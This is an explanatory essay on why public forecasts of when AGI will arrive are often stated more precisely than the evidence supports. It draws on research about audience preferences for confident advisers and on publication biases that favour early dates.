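# Incentives for False Precision in Public Forecasts of Advanced AI

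## What a forecast of AI's arrival contains and what a single date leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and most forecasters use their own definitions. Governments, investors and students choosing a career can use forecasts of its arrival to estimate how much time they have. Few serious forecasters think they know the year. They consider a range of years possible, often spanning decades, with some years much more likely than others. But the public often hears only a single year, such as 2027 or 2030.

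False precision means stating a forecast more narrowly than the forecaster's evidence or own beliefs support. A small example is a builder who thinks a kitchen will take between six weeks and four months but tells the customer "ten weeks". He does this because the customer wants a number and a rival may offer one. It is harder to establish whether audiences, editors, funders and forecasting websites put the same pressure on people who talk about AI. The first step is to be clear about what a complete forecast contains.

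### Distributions and how to judge them

A forecaster can divide 100 per cent of the probability among the years in which an event might happen and a final category for "much later, or never". Years the forecaster thinks likelier get a larger share. The result is a probability distribution, and the event, such as the arrival of AGI or a given score on a given test, is the milestone.

The mode of a forecast is the year the forecaster considers most likely. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives even odds that the milestone will have arrived. The two coincide when the distribution is symmetrical, but forecasts of AI's arrival rarely are. The milestone can't arrive before today but could arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the earlier years, with a long tail of later ones, and the median falls after the mode. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to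 the 90th, leaving out the earliest 10% of the probability and the latest 10%. A forecaster who gives such an interval expects the arrival date to fall outside it one time in five.

A point forecast is a single date with no range around it. It could be the mode, the median, or just the year in which someone set a story, and the listener usually can't tell which.

One outcome rarely shows whether a distribution was any good, since events with a 20% chance should happen fairly often. A forecaster can be tested over many forecasts, because events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. The match between the stated chances and the actual frequencies is called calibration, and people are poorly calibrated. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes the standard exercise, in which researchers ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile,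 and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. The ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Moore and Healy call this overprecision, meaning a distribution narrower than reality warrants. They distinguish it from overestimation (thinking you scored higher than you did) and overplacement (thinking you beat other people when you didn't), which earlier researchers had often lumped together with it.

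Some ways of asking the question widen the ranges people give, but in the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, they never made the ranges too wide. Those studies used quiz questions whose answers could be looked up, and forecasting a technology is a different task. Still, if people give overly narrow ranges even with no audience to impress, a narrow AI forecast is not by itself evidence that anybody rewarded it.

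A forecast can be well calibrated and still be of little use. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, an announcer who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A colleague who gives 90% on some mornings and 5% on others, and is also well calibrated, is much more useful. Her forecasts are sharper, meaning that they concentrate more of the probability on one outcome. Sharper forecasts are better as long as they remain calibrated.

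### One forecast in full

Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, and forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group. He has a reputation as a leading believer in short timelines. His milestone in early 2026 was an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), calls a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The mode of his distribution was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Divided by US presidential terms, the tokens lay like this:

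| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Any later term | 24% | 100% |

Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the milestone to arrive, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by the end of that year. A reader who takes "2028" to mean "by 2028" therefore has his forecast backwards.

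"2030" is better because it marks the year by which he gave even odds of arrival, but it is only the median of his distribution. It leaves out a one-in-ten chance of arrival by 2027 and a slightly larger chance of arrival after 2050. It also leaves out the skew. The median is about three years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th percentile is more than twenty years after the median, so even "2030, give or take three years" would misstate what he believed. A ministry that prepared only for 2030 would be unprepared if the milestone came in the current term, and would have to maintain its plans for years if it came after 2037. Those two cases together had more than half the probability.

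"Four years" is the same median counted from early 2026. Most people would hear it as roughly three to five years, which means early 2029 to early 2031. That window falls within a single presidential term, and Kokotajlo gave the whole term 35%, so listeners come away fairly sure of something he thought had at most about a one in three chance. The phrase also becomes outdated, because an article that repeats it a year later moves the date to 2031 even though nobody has changed their forecast.

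Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that the same milestone would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

### False precision and the things it resembles

Overprecision, in Moore and Healy's sense, is a fault in what a person believes. False precision includes overprecision, but it also includes stating a narrow range while believing a wide one. Had Kokotajlo told an interviewer in early 2026 that such an AI "will arrive in 2030", his statement would have been falsely precise even though he still believed in a wide range of dates. He published the full range, so a reporter who repeated only "2030" would have been the one who narrowed it. Rewards affect the two faults differently. An invitation to appear on television can change what a forecaster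 says by the same evening, but it is much less obvious that it changes what he believes.

A forecast that gives probabilities can still be overprecise. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved but that their modelling and evidence had improved, "so we feel somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they used a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, to estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August distribution had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Events with a 4% probability happen one time in 25, so this result alone is weak evidence of overprecision. But Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model rather than attributing the result to bad luck.

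A narrow forecast can also be proper. Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse over southern Spain and Egypt on 2 August 2027, and widening that to "the late 2020s" would mislead people. Nothing in AI is that regular, but some near-term measures are fairly predictable. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a finished round of forecasting in which the combined forecast was about right on scores on named tests (benchmarks). Someone with that record could reasonably give a narrow range for next year's score on such a test, but the record doesn't justify an equally narrow range for bigger milestones. Forecasters who expected AI better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well in that round as those who expected it later, so skill with the near-term questions did little to show which group had the right date.

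How confident a speaker sounds is separate from how precise her forecast is. One speaker might say firmly that nobody can pin the date down and that her own 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2055. Another might apologise for guessing and offer "2029, I suppose?" The second forecast is more precise, even though the speaker sounds less sure. A listener may well prefer the first speaker for her assurance, and an experiment that counted this as a preference for precision would be mistaking the effect of her manner for the effect of her forecast.

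People also tend to assume that an early date is overprecise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Leaders of AI companies had expected it to advance slightly faster than it did. Todd's rule of thumb is to read their "six months" as six to 18 months. That correction keeps their date as the early end of a range, so if Todd is right, their forecasts mostly lacked the range. Late dates can have the same defect. A professor who rules out AGI before 2060 assigns no probability to the next three decades, which is an extremely strong claim and needs equally strong evidence.

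The claim that advanced AI "could come soon" has the opposite failing from a single date, because it is too vague ever to be proved wrong. It sounds modest and resembles a hedged forecast such as "a 30% chance by 2030", but the hedged forecast can eventually be scored along with the forecaster's others to measure her calibration. Someone who makes only the vague claim risks nothing, so anyone comparing how bold and cautious forecasters fare should not count it as a cautious forecast.

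### A precise year for an undefined event

A forecast's milestone can be as vague as its date. The State of AI Report is an annual survey by the venture investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them in public, which most commentators on AI never do. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Under the grading rules in the State of AI Report (2026), every prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline".

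State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), published on 8 October, lists nine predictions. Eight describe something an outsider could at least look for, such as a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something. The last reads in full "AGI 2027." It has a deadline, but the page doesn't define AGI, so the prediction has no threshold and arguably no named event.

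Whether Benaich's prediction counts as correct will depend on which definition of AGI the grader uses. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best AI of the day should count as AGI, and by that standard the prediction was already true when Benaich made it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post about whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction, compares it with the definition used in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of experts. That definition requires AI to outperform top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The world at the end of 2027 could easily meet the looser standard and fail the stricter one.

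Benaich's own record shows how a numerical threshold makes a prediction easier to score. In 2025 he predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that advertising spending tied to such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, but on the available evidence neither figure was met, and the prediction was scored as a miss. Without the figures, he could have counted it as correct. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted, without a threshold, that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion without major alternatives. The report's scorecard lists that prediction as a partial hit, with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

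Lee argues that since nobody agrees on what AGI is, choosing a definition more or less determines the year, so giving a date without a definition might be more honest. This argument has some merit, but the disagreement is a reason to give several dates for several definitions, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues do. Their coding milestone, for instance, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, but people who disagree about whether the milestone has been reached would at least be using the same definition.

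There is little evidence that "AGI 2027" was a bid for attention. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the essay that launched the edition, highlighted three of the nine predictions, all among the more specific ones. It left out the bare date, though a launch essay is an obvious place to use one to attract readers.

### Who gains when the range goes

A forecaster may leave the range of dates out of an interview, an editor may cut it from a headline, or a reader may see it and a week later remember only the year. Giving a single year may bring the forecaster attention, money or a reputation for foresight, at the risk that the year passes and nothing happens. Whoever reports the forecast gets a shorter and more striking story. The audience gets a date to plan around, which feels useful but can be a poor guide when the forecast has a spread like Kokotajlo's.

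People can easily misjudge who gains from giving a single date for AI, and how much, because such dates are often also early and the people who give them often speak with assurance. If a talk on AGI in 2027 fills a hall and a talk on AGI in 2050 leaves it half empty, the organisers learn that a near date draws a crowd, but not whether leaving out the range does. To find that out, they would need to compare attendance at two talks with the same speaker, milestone and median, only one of which gave the 80% interval.

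## Whether audiences prefer forecasters who sound certain

Nobody seems to have tested whether audiences prefer AI forecasters who sound certain. Psychologists and economists have run many such experiments with ball games, share prices and the weights of strangers in photographs. People favour advisers who sound sure, but in most of the experiments they don't mind being given a range. A common reading of this work is that hedging loses a forecaster her audience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was partly right when he wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty is rational but "is not what people and organizations want". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes that line before describing newer experiments with contrary results. Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers use the word "confidence" for quite different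 things.

### Strong verbs and Twitter followers

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, asked what makes pundits popular, given that many famous ones are often wrong. They chose sport because a game has a result on a known day, whereas someone who recommends a share can always say that it hasn't risen yet. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected every tweet containing a team's name, nickname or city. They searched these tweets, more than a billion in all, for sentence patterns used to predict a winner, and found 1.6 million predictions.

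Smith and Wooten measured confidence by the strength of the verbs in predictions, using a ranking that other researchers had already made. They counted "the bears will destroy the dogs" as confident and "the bears will beat the dogs" as not confident. They then used a regression to estimate how follower counts varied with confidence and accuracy, holding fixed other factors such as the age of the account and how often its owner tweeted. Among professionals, always using strong verbs was associated with almost 17% more followers, and always being right with about 3.5% more. Among amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%.

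The small reward for accuracy is reasonable when followers have few predictions to judge by. The professional accounts that Smith and Wooten list as examples had made between 9 and 39 predictions each. If a hundred people predicted ten evenly matched games by tossing a coin, about five would get eight or more right, so it is sensible for a follower to ignore a short run of correct predictions.

The reward for confidence is harder to interpret, because a regression of this kind can't show that strong verbs bring followers. Most of the followers had presumably arrived before the playoffs began, and people with large followings may write more boldly. Funny or combative writers may also use more strong verbs but attract followers for their humor or combativeness. Smith and Wooten controlled for how much people tweeted but not for how entertaining they were, and gave no margins of error for their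 percentages.

A bigger problem with using the result as evidence about false precision is that "the bears will beat the dogs" is as definite a forecast as "the bears will destroy the dogs", and neither contains a probability. The 17% is therefore the gain from forceful language among people who had all left out the uncertainty. By the same coding, "AI will demolish office work some time between 2028 and 2045" would count as confident, despite its 17-year range.

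Smith and Wooten argue that the similar figures for amateurs show that audiences want confidence, since amateurs gain followers without a television producer selecting them. This seems fair, though limited. Their data also have an advantage over nearly all the experiments on this question because Twitter users choose whom to follow, whereas laboratory participants have to listen to whichever advisers the researcher gives them.

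### Advisers who compete to sell their advice

Experiments can test whether sounding certain causes audiences to prefer a forecaster, which the evidence from tweets can't establish. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to judge two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other gave more extreme chances than his record justified. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the later two his confidence affected how much they thought he knew. Asked which adviser they would hire, two thirds picked the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University (2001). Price and Stone called this a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

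*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) added money and competition. Some participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, for cash, and others sold them advice. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) describes the rules. Each adviser divided 100% of probability among ten-pound ranges. A cautious adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighboring range, while a bold one might put 100% on 170–179. Before each guess, the guesser chose one of four advisers to buy from. The guesser could see how each adviser had divided the percentages but not which weights they belonged to.

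Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a *New Scientist* report on an eight-round game in which guessers bought advice. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisers responded by giving narrower and narrower answers, which were no more accurate. In the later rounds, the guessers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger than this tendency.

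In a second experiment, Radzevick and Moore gave each guesser a single adviser, whose advice the guesser could buy or refuse. The advisers were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but they no longer grew more overconfident from round to round. A third experiment showed that competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others. Having rivals made advisers narrow their answers further, and AI forecasters have rivals too.

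However, the guessers' task was like choosing among four AI forecasters while knowing how wide each one's range was but not which years it covered. Without other information, choosing the narrowest range is reasonable if precise people tend to know more, and Moore himself said that they often do. Readers of real AI forecasts can see the dates, and usually some of the argument and the forecaster's background, so they have less need to rely on width.

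The advisers' stated confidence escalated even though they got no better at guessing strangers' weights, so they were probably stating narrower distributions than they believed because narrow ones sold. Van Zant's 2022 work on self-promotion among advisers supports that reading. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) cites it as evidence that overconfident statements come partly from a wish to make a good impression, and that this wish may have some basis in how people respond. If so, some false precision is deliberate, though these experiments don't show how much.

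### Sounding unsure and giving a range

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that varied how sure an adviser sounded separately from how much uncertainty the advice contained. Some participants heard "The Chicago Cubs will win this game", and others heard the same prediction after the words "I am not sure, but I think". Other versions put the uncertainty in the advice itself. The adviser gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them "more likely" to win, or predicted that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

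Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a probability or a range, whom they sometimes rated higher. When choosing between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice contained the uncertainty. Chicago Booth Review reports that "probably" was the only hedge within the advice that did badly. If this carries over to AI forecasts, even a forecaster who only wants to be liked would do better to say "a 60% chance of AGI by 2032" than "AGI will probably arrive by 2032".

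Liking an adviser isn't the same as doing what he recommends. The 2023 paper therefore measured behaviour, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People first made their own prediction, for instance of the total points in an American football game. They then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser, and in most of the studies they chose which of the two numbers to submit for a cash bonus. Half of them saw only "45 total points". The other half also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The best guess was the same either way, which makes this a close relative of the two-talks comparison. Four of the studies came out like this:

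| What participants predicted | Participants | Chose the adviser's number when it came alone | Chose it when it came with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in basketball games | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Hits in baseball games | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Points in American football games | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Preferences of 100 other people | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% range) or 40.8% (95% range) |

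The range did better than the bare number in 11 of the 12 studies, significantly so in seven. The exception was the baseball study in the table, where the difference was well within chance. In the sports studies, the range's typical gain was about three percentage points. That gain is small and was often not statistically significant in individual studies, but it is the opposite of what Kahneman's remark would suggest.

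Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range shows people when their own guess is out of line. Someone who predicted 70 points has a reason to switch if she learns that the model gives a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points, but not if she sees only "45". A range also made people more willing to follow bad advice. In one study, people chose an adviser's random numbers 35.4% of the time with a range and 31.1% without. A forecaster with no skill can therefore benefit from giving a range, so a range isn't proof of care.

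Research on science communication supports the same conclusion. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, gathered 48 publications with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. They sorted the experiments by the kind of uncertainty in the message and found that when scientists gave a range or a probability, it had positive effects or none on belief, trust and willingness to act. Their table includes one partial exception, a 1995 paper on chemical hazards in which giving a range made people trust the source more but think it less expert. Many of the experiments had small samples, and researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect.

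Gustafson and Rice found no experiment in which reporting disagreement among experts helped, and many in which it lowered people's belief in a finding or made them think scientists were less sure. AI forecasts reach the public with both ranges and disagreement attached. One forecaster might give an 80% interval from 2027 to 2050, while a newspaper might report that one expert expects AGI in 2027 and another in 2050. On this evidence, the newspaper's version is more likely to make readers discount the whole subject, even though the years are the same. A forecaster who drops her range to seem credible may be guarding against a reaction that people have to disagreement among experts, not to ranges.

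### When a narrower range wins

The difference between manner and precision explains much of the conflict. Smith and Wooten's strong verbs are a matter of manner, and so is "I am not sure". But Price and Stone's overconfident adviser and his rival both gave probabilities, and his were more extreme, so manner doesn't explain why he won. The weight-guessing game also rewarded narrow distributions themselves. Some of the evidence does show a preference for precision, and it needs another explanation.

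Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, propose that people judge an estimate by both its accuracy and its informativeness, and will give up some of one for more of the other. In one of their studies, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They were told that the right answer was 159, yet 90% preferred "140–150", which did not include it.

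Yaniv and Foster measure the error of a range by dividing the distance from its midpoint to the truth by its width. For "140–150" the midpoint is 145, so the error is 14 divided by 10, or 1.4. For "50–300" it is 16 divided by 250, or about 0.06. The wide range is far more accurate by this measure, but it is almost useless to the listener, and the narrow one missed by only nine countries, so it is not foolish to prefer the narrow one. The measure also penalises excess precision. Somebody who answered "144–146" would have the same midpoint but an error of 7, five times as large, because he claimed to know much more.

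In the Gaertig and Simmons studies, the alternative to a range was a bare number with no stated precision, and people didn't prefer the bare number. In the studies where people preferred more precision, they were comparing one stated degree of certainty with another. A forecaster therefore seems to gain little by leaving out her range, but she may lose to a rival whose range is narrower. "2030, with an 80% chance of 2027 to 2050" should appeal to audiences about as much as plain "2030", and less than "2030, with an 80% chance of 2029 to 2031". Nobody has tested all three together, so this is an inference from separate experiments with different tasks.

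In the study about other people's preferences, a 95% range was no less persuasive than a 75% range, although it was wider. This is weak evidence against a preference for precision, because the two ranges described the same uncertainty. Being 95% sure instead of 75% sure requires a wider range, and a participant who read the percentage could see that. Each participant also saw only one kind of range, so none of them chose between a precise adviser and a vague one.

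The trade-off may explain some of the overprecision that Moore and Healy describe even in people who have no audience to impress. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave 42 general-knowledge questions to several groups of about 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, with whatever precision felt comfortable. Another had to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the first's, and contained the answer only 43% of the time. People apparently kept giving ranges that would be useful in conversation even when the instructions asked for near-certainty. A lifetime of small social rewards for being informative could produce that habit, in which case a narrow AI forecast might reflect what audiences want even if the forecaster never thought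 about them.

### From a ball game to an event years away

Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward a forecast for being informative as soon as they hear it, but can reward it for being accurate only after the event happens. For a baseball game or tomorrow's rain, the wait is a day or less. For AGI it may be decades, and because people define AGI differently, they may not agree even then on whether the forecast was accurate.

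The length of the gap between a forecast and its outcome probably matters a great deal. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people, mostly students, guess weights from photographs with help from an invented adviser. The adviser's confidence averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five, and participants learned the true weight each time. With that feedback, confidence helped only the advisers who were right, and participants gave confident advisers who were wrong low ratings for credibility. In a second study, participants either got no feedback or had to pay for it, and confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the record of a more confident adviser, which made his errors somewhat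 less likely to be discovered.

Forecasts of AGI are much closer to the second study. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores provide some feedback, for readers who look it up. Feedback also comes sooner for early dates. A pundit who says "2027" can be proved wrong within about a year, while one who says "2060" with equal confidence is safe for most of a career. If audiences punish confident errors only once they see them, they will punish early dates first, however precise the late ones are.

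*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that audiences also differ in how they interpret confidence. People who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed fairly certain. The arrival of AGI is very uncertain, so a forecaster who confidently names one year may impress a general audience and put off a more reflective one. The paper also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. A forecaster who is 95% sure about next year's benchmark score and 40% sure about AGI by 2030 might therefore seem more expert by stating both figures.

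Climate research is the nearest match for time scale, since its projections run decades ahead. Gaertig and Simmons cite experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted projections of temperature or sea level more when they came with a 90% range. That is some reason to think ranges remain harmless when the outcome is far off. But a climate projection estimates a quantity at a known date, while an AGI forecast estimates the date itself. Forecasters also tend to say that their models may be missing something important, and this admission can make people respond less well. According to Gustafson and Rice's table, a 2019 climate experiment by Howe and colleagues found that a range improved people's responses, but not when the message also mentioned gaps in knowledge.

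The width of the ranges is another reason for caution. The football range ran from 30 to 60 points around a best guess of 45, and a fan would find that believable and useful. To someone planning a career, Kokotajlo's interval from 2027 to some time after 2050 may look more like "50–300". Gaertig and Simmons recommend "reasonably-sized" ranges, and their experiments don't show how people would react to a range that covers most of a working life.

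Experiments that pay small bonuses for guessing points and weights may also be a poor guide to how people treat advice that matters to them. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), an analysis of contestants on a television game show, found that they sought advice more when more money was at stake and relied on it relatively heavily, whereas people in laboratory experiments usually rely on advice too little. It concludes that results from tightly controlled experiments may not reflect how people take advice in public and under pressure. That caution applies to the experiments on both sides of the argument, the one with sellers of weight guesses and the one with football ranges.

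Only one recent experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts to different AI timelines. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who read the shorter timelines became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. They did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would come or what the government should do, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the survey took place in March 2024. People who have since watched AI take over much of programming might react more strongly.

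Menon and Zhang varied how soon the AI would arrive, so their result concerns the effect of early dates, not precise ones. Even that effect was weak, which is some evidence against the idea that a near date is enough to grip an audience. But their participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. People scrolling through the news choose what to read, and a date that barely changes their opinions could still determine which headline they click on.

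## Which AI predictions get published and reported

A forecast reaches readers only if someone states it publicly and someone else publishes it. Both steps can favour early dates even if every forecaster is sincere. For example, people who expect human-level AI in 2030 may talk about it much more often than people who expect it in 2090. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and last updated in 2017, gives five reasons to expect this bias.

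### Why early dates reach the public

People are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't hold it. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though probably not because most people believe in homeopathy. Authors want to surprise their readers, so those with ordinary expectations about AI have less reason to publish them. This favours both very early and very late dates, and which forecasts are surprising changes over time. In 2015, it was startling to predict human-level AI within ten years. Several heads of AI companies now predict something similar, so a book firmly predicting "not before 2100" might surprise readers more.

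Near events also worry people more than distant ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about its effects than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. Newsrooms can favor near-term predictions too. Columbia Journalism Review describes several prominent technology writers urging their colleagues to treat AGI as the most urgent story of the moment, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected it in 2090.

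The third and fourth reasons concern how people collect predictions, and the fifth concerns who becomes an expert. These take more explaining.

### The bet and the ten books

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000, to go to charity, on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, human judges exchange text messages with a computer and a person and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil thought a machine would pass and Kapor thought it wouldn't (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). The bet's page, *Bet 1* (2002), lists Kapor as the predictor, with the proposition that "no computer" would have passed by 2029, and Kurzweil as the challenger.

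The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, had a collection of past predictions about AI. According to AI Impacts, the collection treated the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, even though Kapor was the formal predictor.

Forecasts that give only a lower limit are easy to leave out of a table of predicted arrival years, because the table has no obvious place for them. In the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, Kurzweil's side gives a year, but Kapor's gives only a lower limit, which is consistent with 2030, 2200 or never. Leaving out such forecasts makes the typical date too early, just as a medical trial would understate survival if it averaged only the patients who had already died.

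The bet is still open. Forecasters on the website Metaculus give Kurzweil's side an 85% chance of winning on the question page for Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Even if Kurzweil wins, a record of what people expected in 2002 should include both men's predictions.

MIRI's collection also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years. They came from a group whose members had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Whoever compiled the entries recorded the first answer as a prediction and ignored the other two. The number 70 came from the question, so it would have been the same whether a tenth or nine tenths of the group had chosen that answer. AI Impacts later corrected at least part of the problem.

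A careful compiler can avoid these errors when both kinds of answer are available. The fourth bias is harder to remove, because people with late dates may say nothing. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it is part of the world they are describing. The others have no reason to bring it up, so the compiler has no predictions from them to record.

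To put numbers on this, suppose that all ten wrote in 2000 and that each expected AI in the middle of a decade, from 2005 to 2095. The median of all ten dates is 2050. The collector gets something quite different, depending on the year the books are about:

| Year the books describe | Authors who mention AI | Median of the recorded dates | Latest recorded date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 2015 | 2025 |
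| 2050 | 5 | 2025 | 2045 |
| 2080 | 8 | 2040 | 2075 |

In the example of books about 2050, the recorded median is 25 years too early, even though nobody lied, exaggerated or made a recording error. In practice, some authors would write "AI will not have arrived by 2050" because they thought readers expected it. Authors are more likely to do this when more people are talking about AI, so the bias should have weakened since 2015.

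### How large the tilt might be

AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of these effects by comparing public statements with surveys. People answer surveys because someone asked them to, usually anonymously, and they mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. Answering a survey also takes far less effort than writing a book. The first four biases should therefore be much weaker in surveys. The median date predicted in surveys was later than the median in public statements by "less than a decade, at a very rough estimate".

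This evidence is thin. AI Impacts attributed the difference to publication biases because it knew of no other reason for surveys and statements to differ, but the two came from different people answering different questions. There were also few statements to compare. Its companion page, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, counts only 41 in the MIRI collection since 2000. Leaving out a handful of people like Kapor could move the median of a group that small by years. A better test would compare what the same people say about the same milestone in public and in an anonymous survey. Nobody seems to have run that test, or to have repeated even the rough comparison since 2017.

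The old estimate also can't be used to correct current forecasts. Adding eight years to a 2015 forecast of 2050 would have been a modest adjustment, but adding eight years to a current forecast of 2030 would roughly triple the wait.

The conditions for the bias still exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that most of the forecasting literature is in blogs, online forums and prediction platforms, not in indexed journals. People write blog posts when they have something to say, so blogs should show the bias more than surveys do. Prediction platforms are in between, since all users see the same questions but choose which to answer.

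Surveys reduce the fifth bias much less, because they mostly question the same experts. People who are optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic may go on to work on AGI. In the MIRI collection, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers also gave earlier dates than other people, though the samples were small and hard to classify. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that the combined predictions were probably too early, by an amount on the order of decades.

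AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could explain the same gaps, since people who work on AGI may know more about it. Later evidence supports this explanation. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* discusses a forecasting tournament in which experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters on most questions, with the widest disagreement on AI. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, the experts had underestimated progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. If optimism were the main cause of their disagreement, the experts should have overestimated progress. Eighteen months is a short period, and the result doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, but it is evidence against adding decades to AI researchers' timelines to correct for supposed optimism.

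### Early dates and narrow ranges

All five biases concern when a forecaster expects AI, and none directly favours a forecaster who is more certain of the date. Someone with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that runs past 2050 still has plenty of reason to worry and to write. Being hopeful about a field doesn't make anyone certain of the year either. The biases therefore explain a record with many early dates much better than one with many single-year forecasts.

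They can still make the record look more certain than the people in it. An author who thinks there is a 60% chance of AI by 2050 will probably include AI in her book about that year, and a collector will then record her as predicting AI before 2050. An author who thinks the chance is 40% will probably leave AI out. Both are quite unsure, but the collection doesn't show it. The range of dates also narrows. In the example of the ten books, the authors' dates span 90 years, but the five recorded dates span only 40. A reader who judged uncertainty by how much published forecasters disagree would underestimate it.

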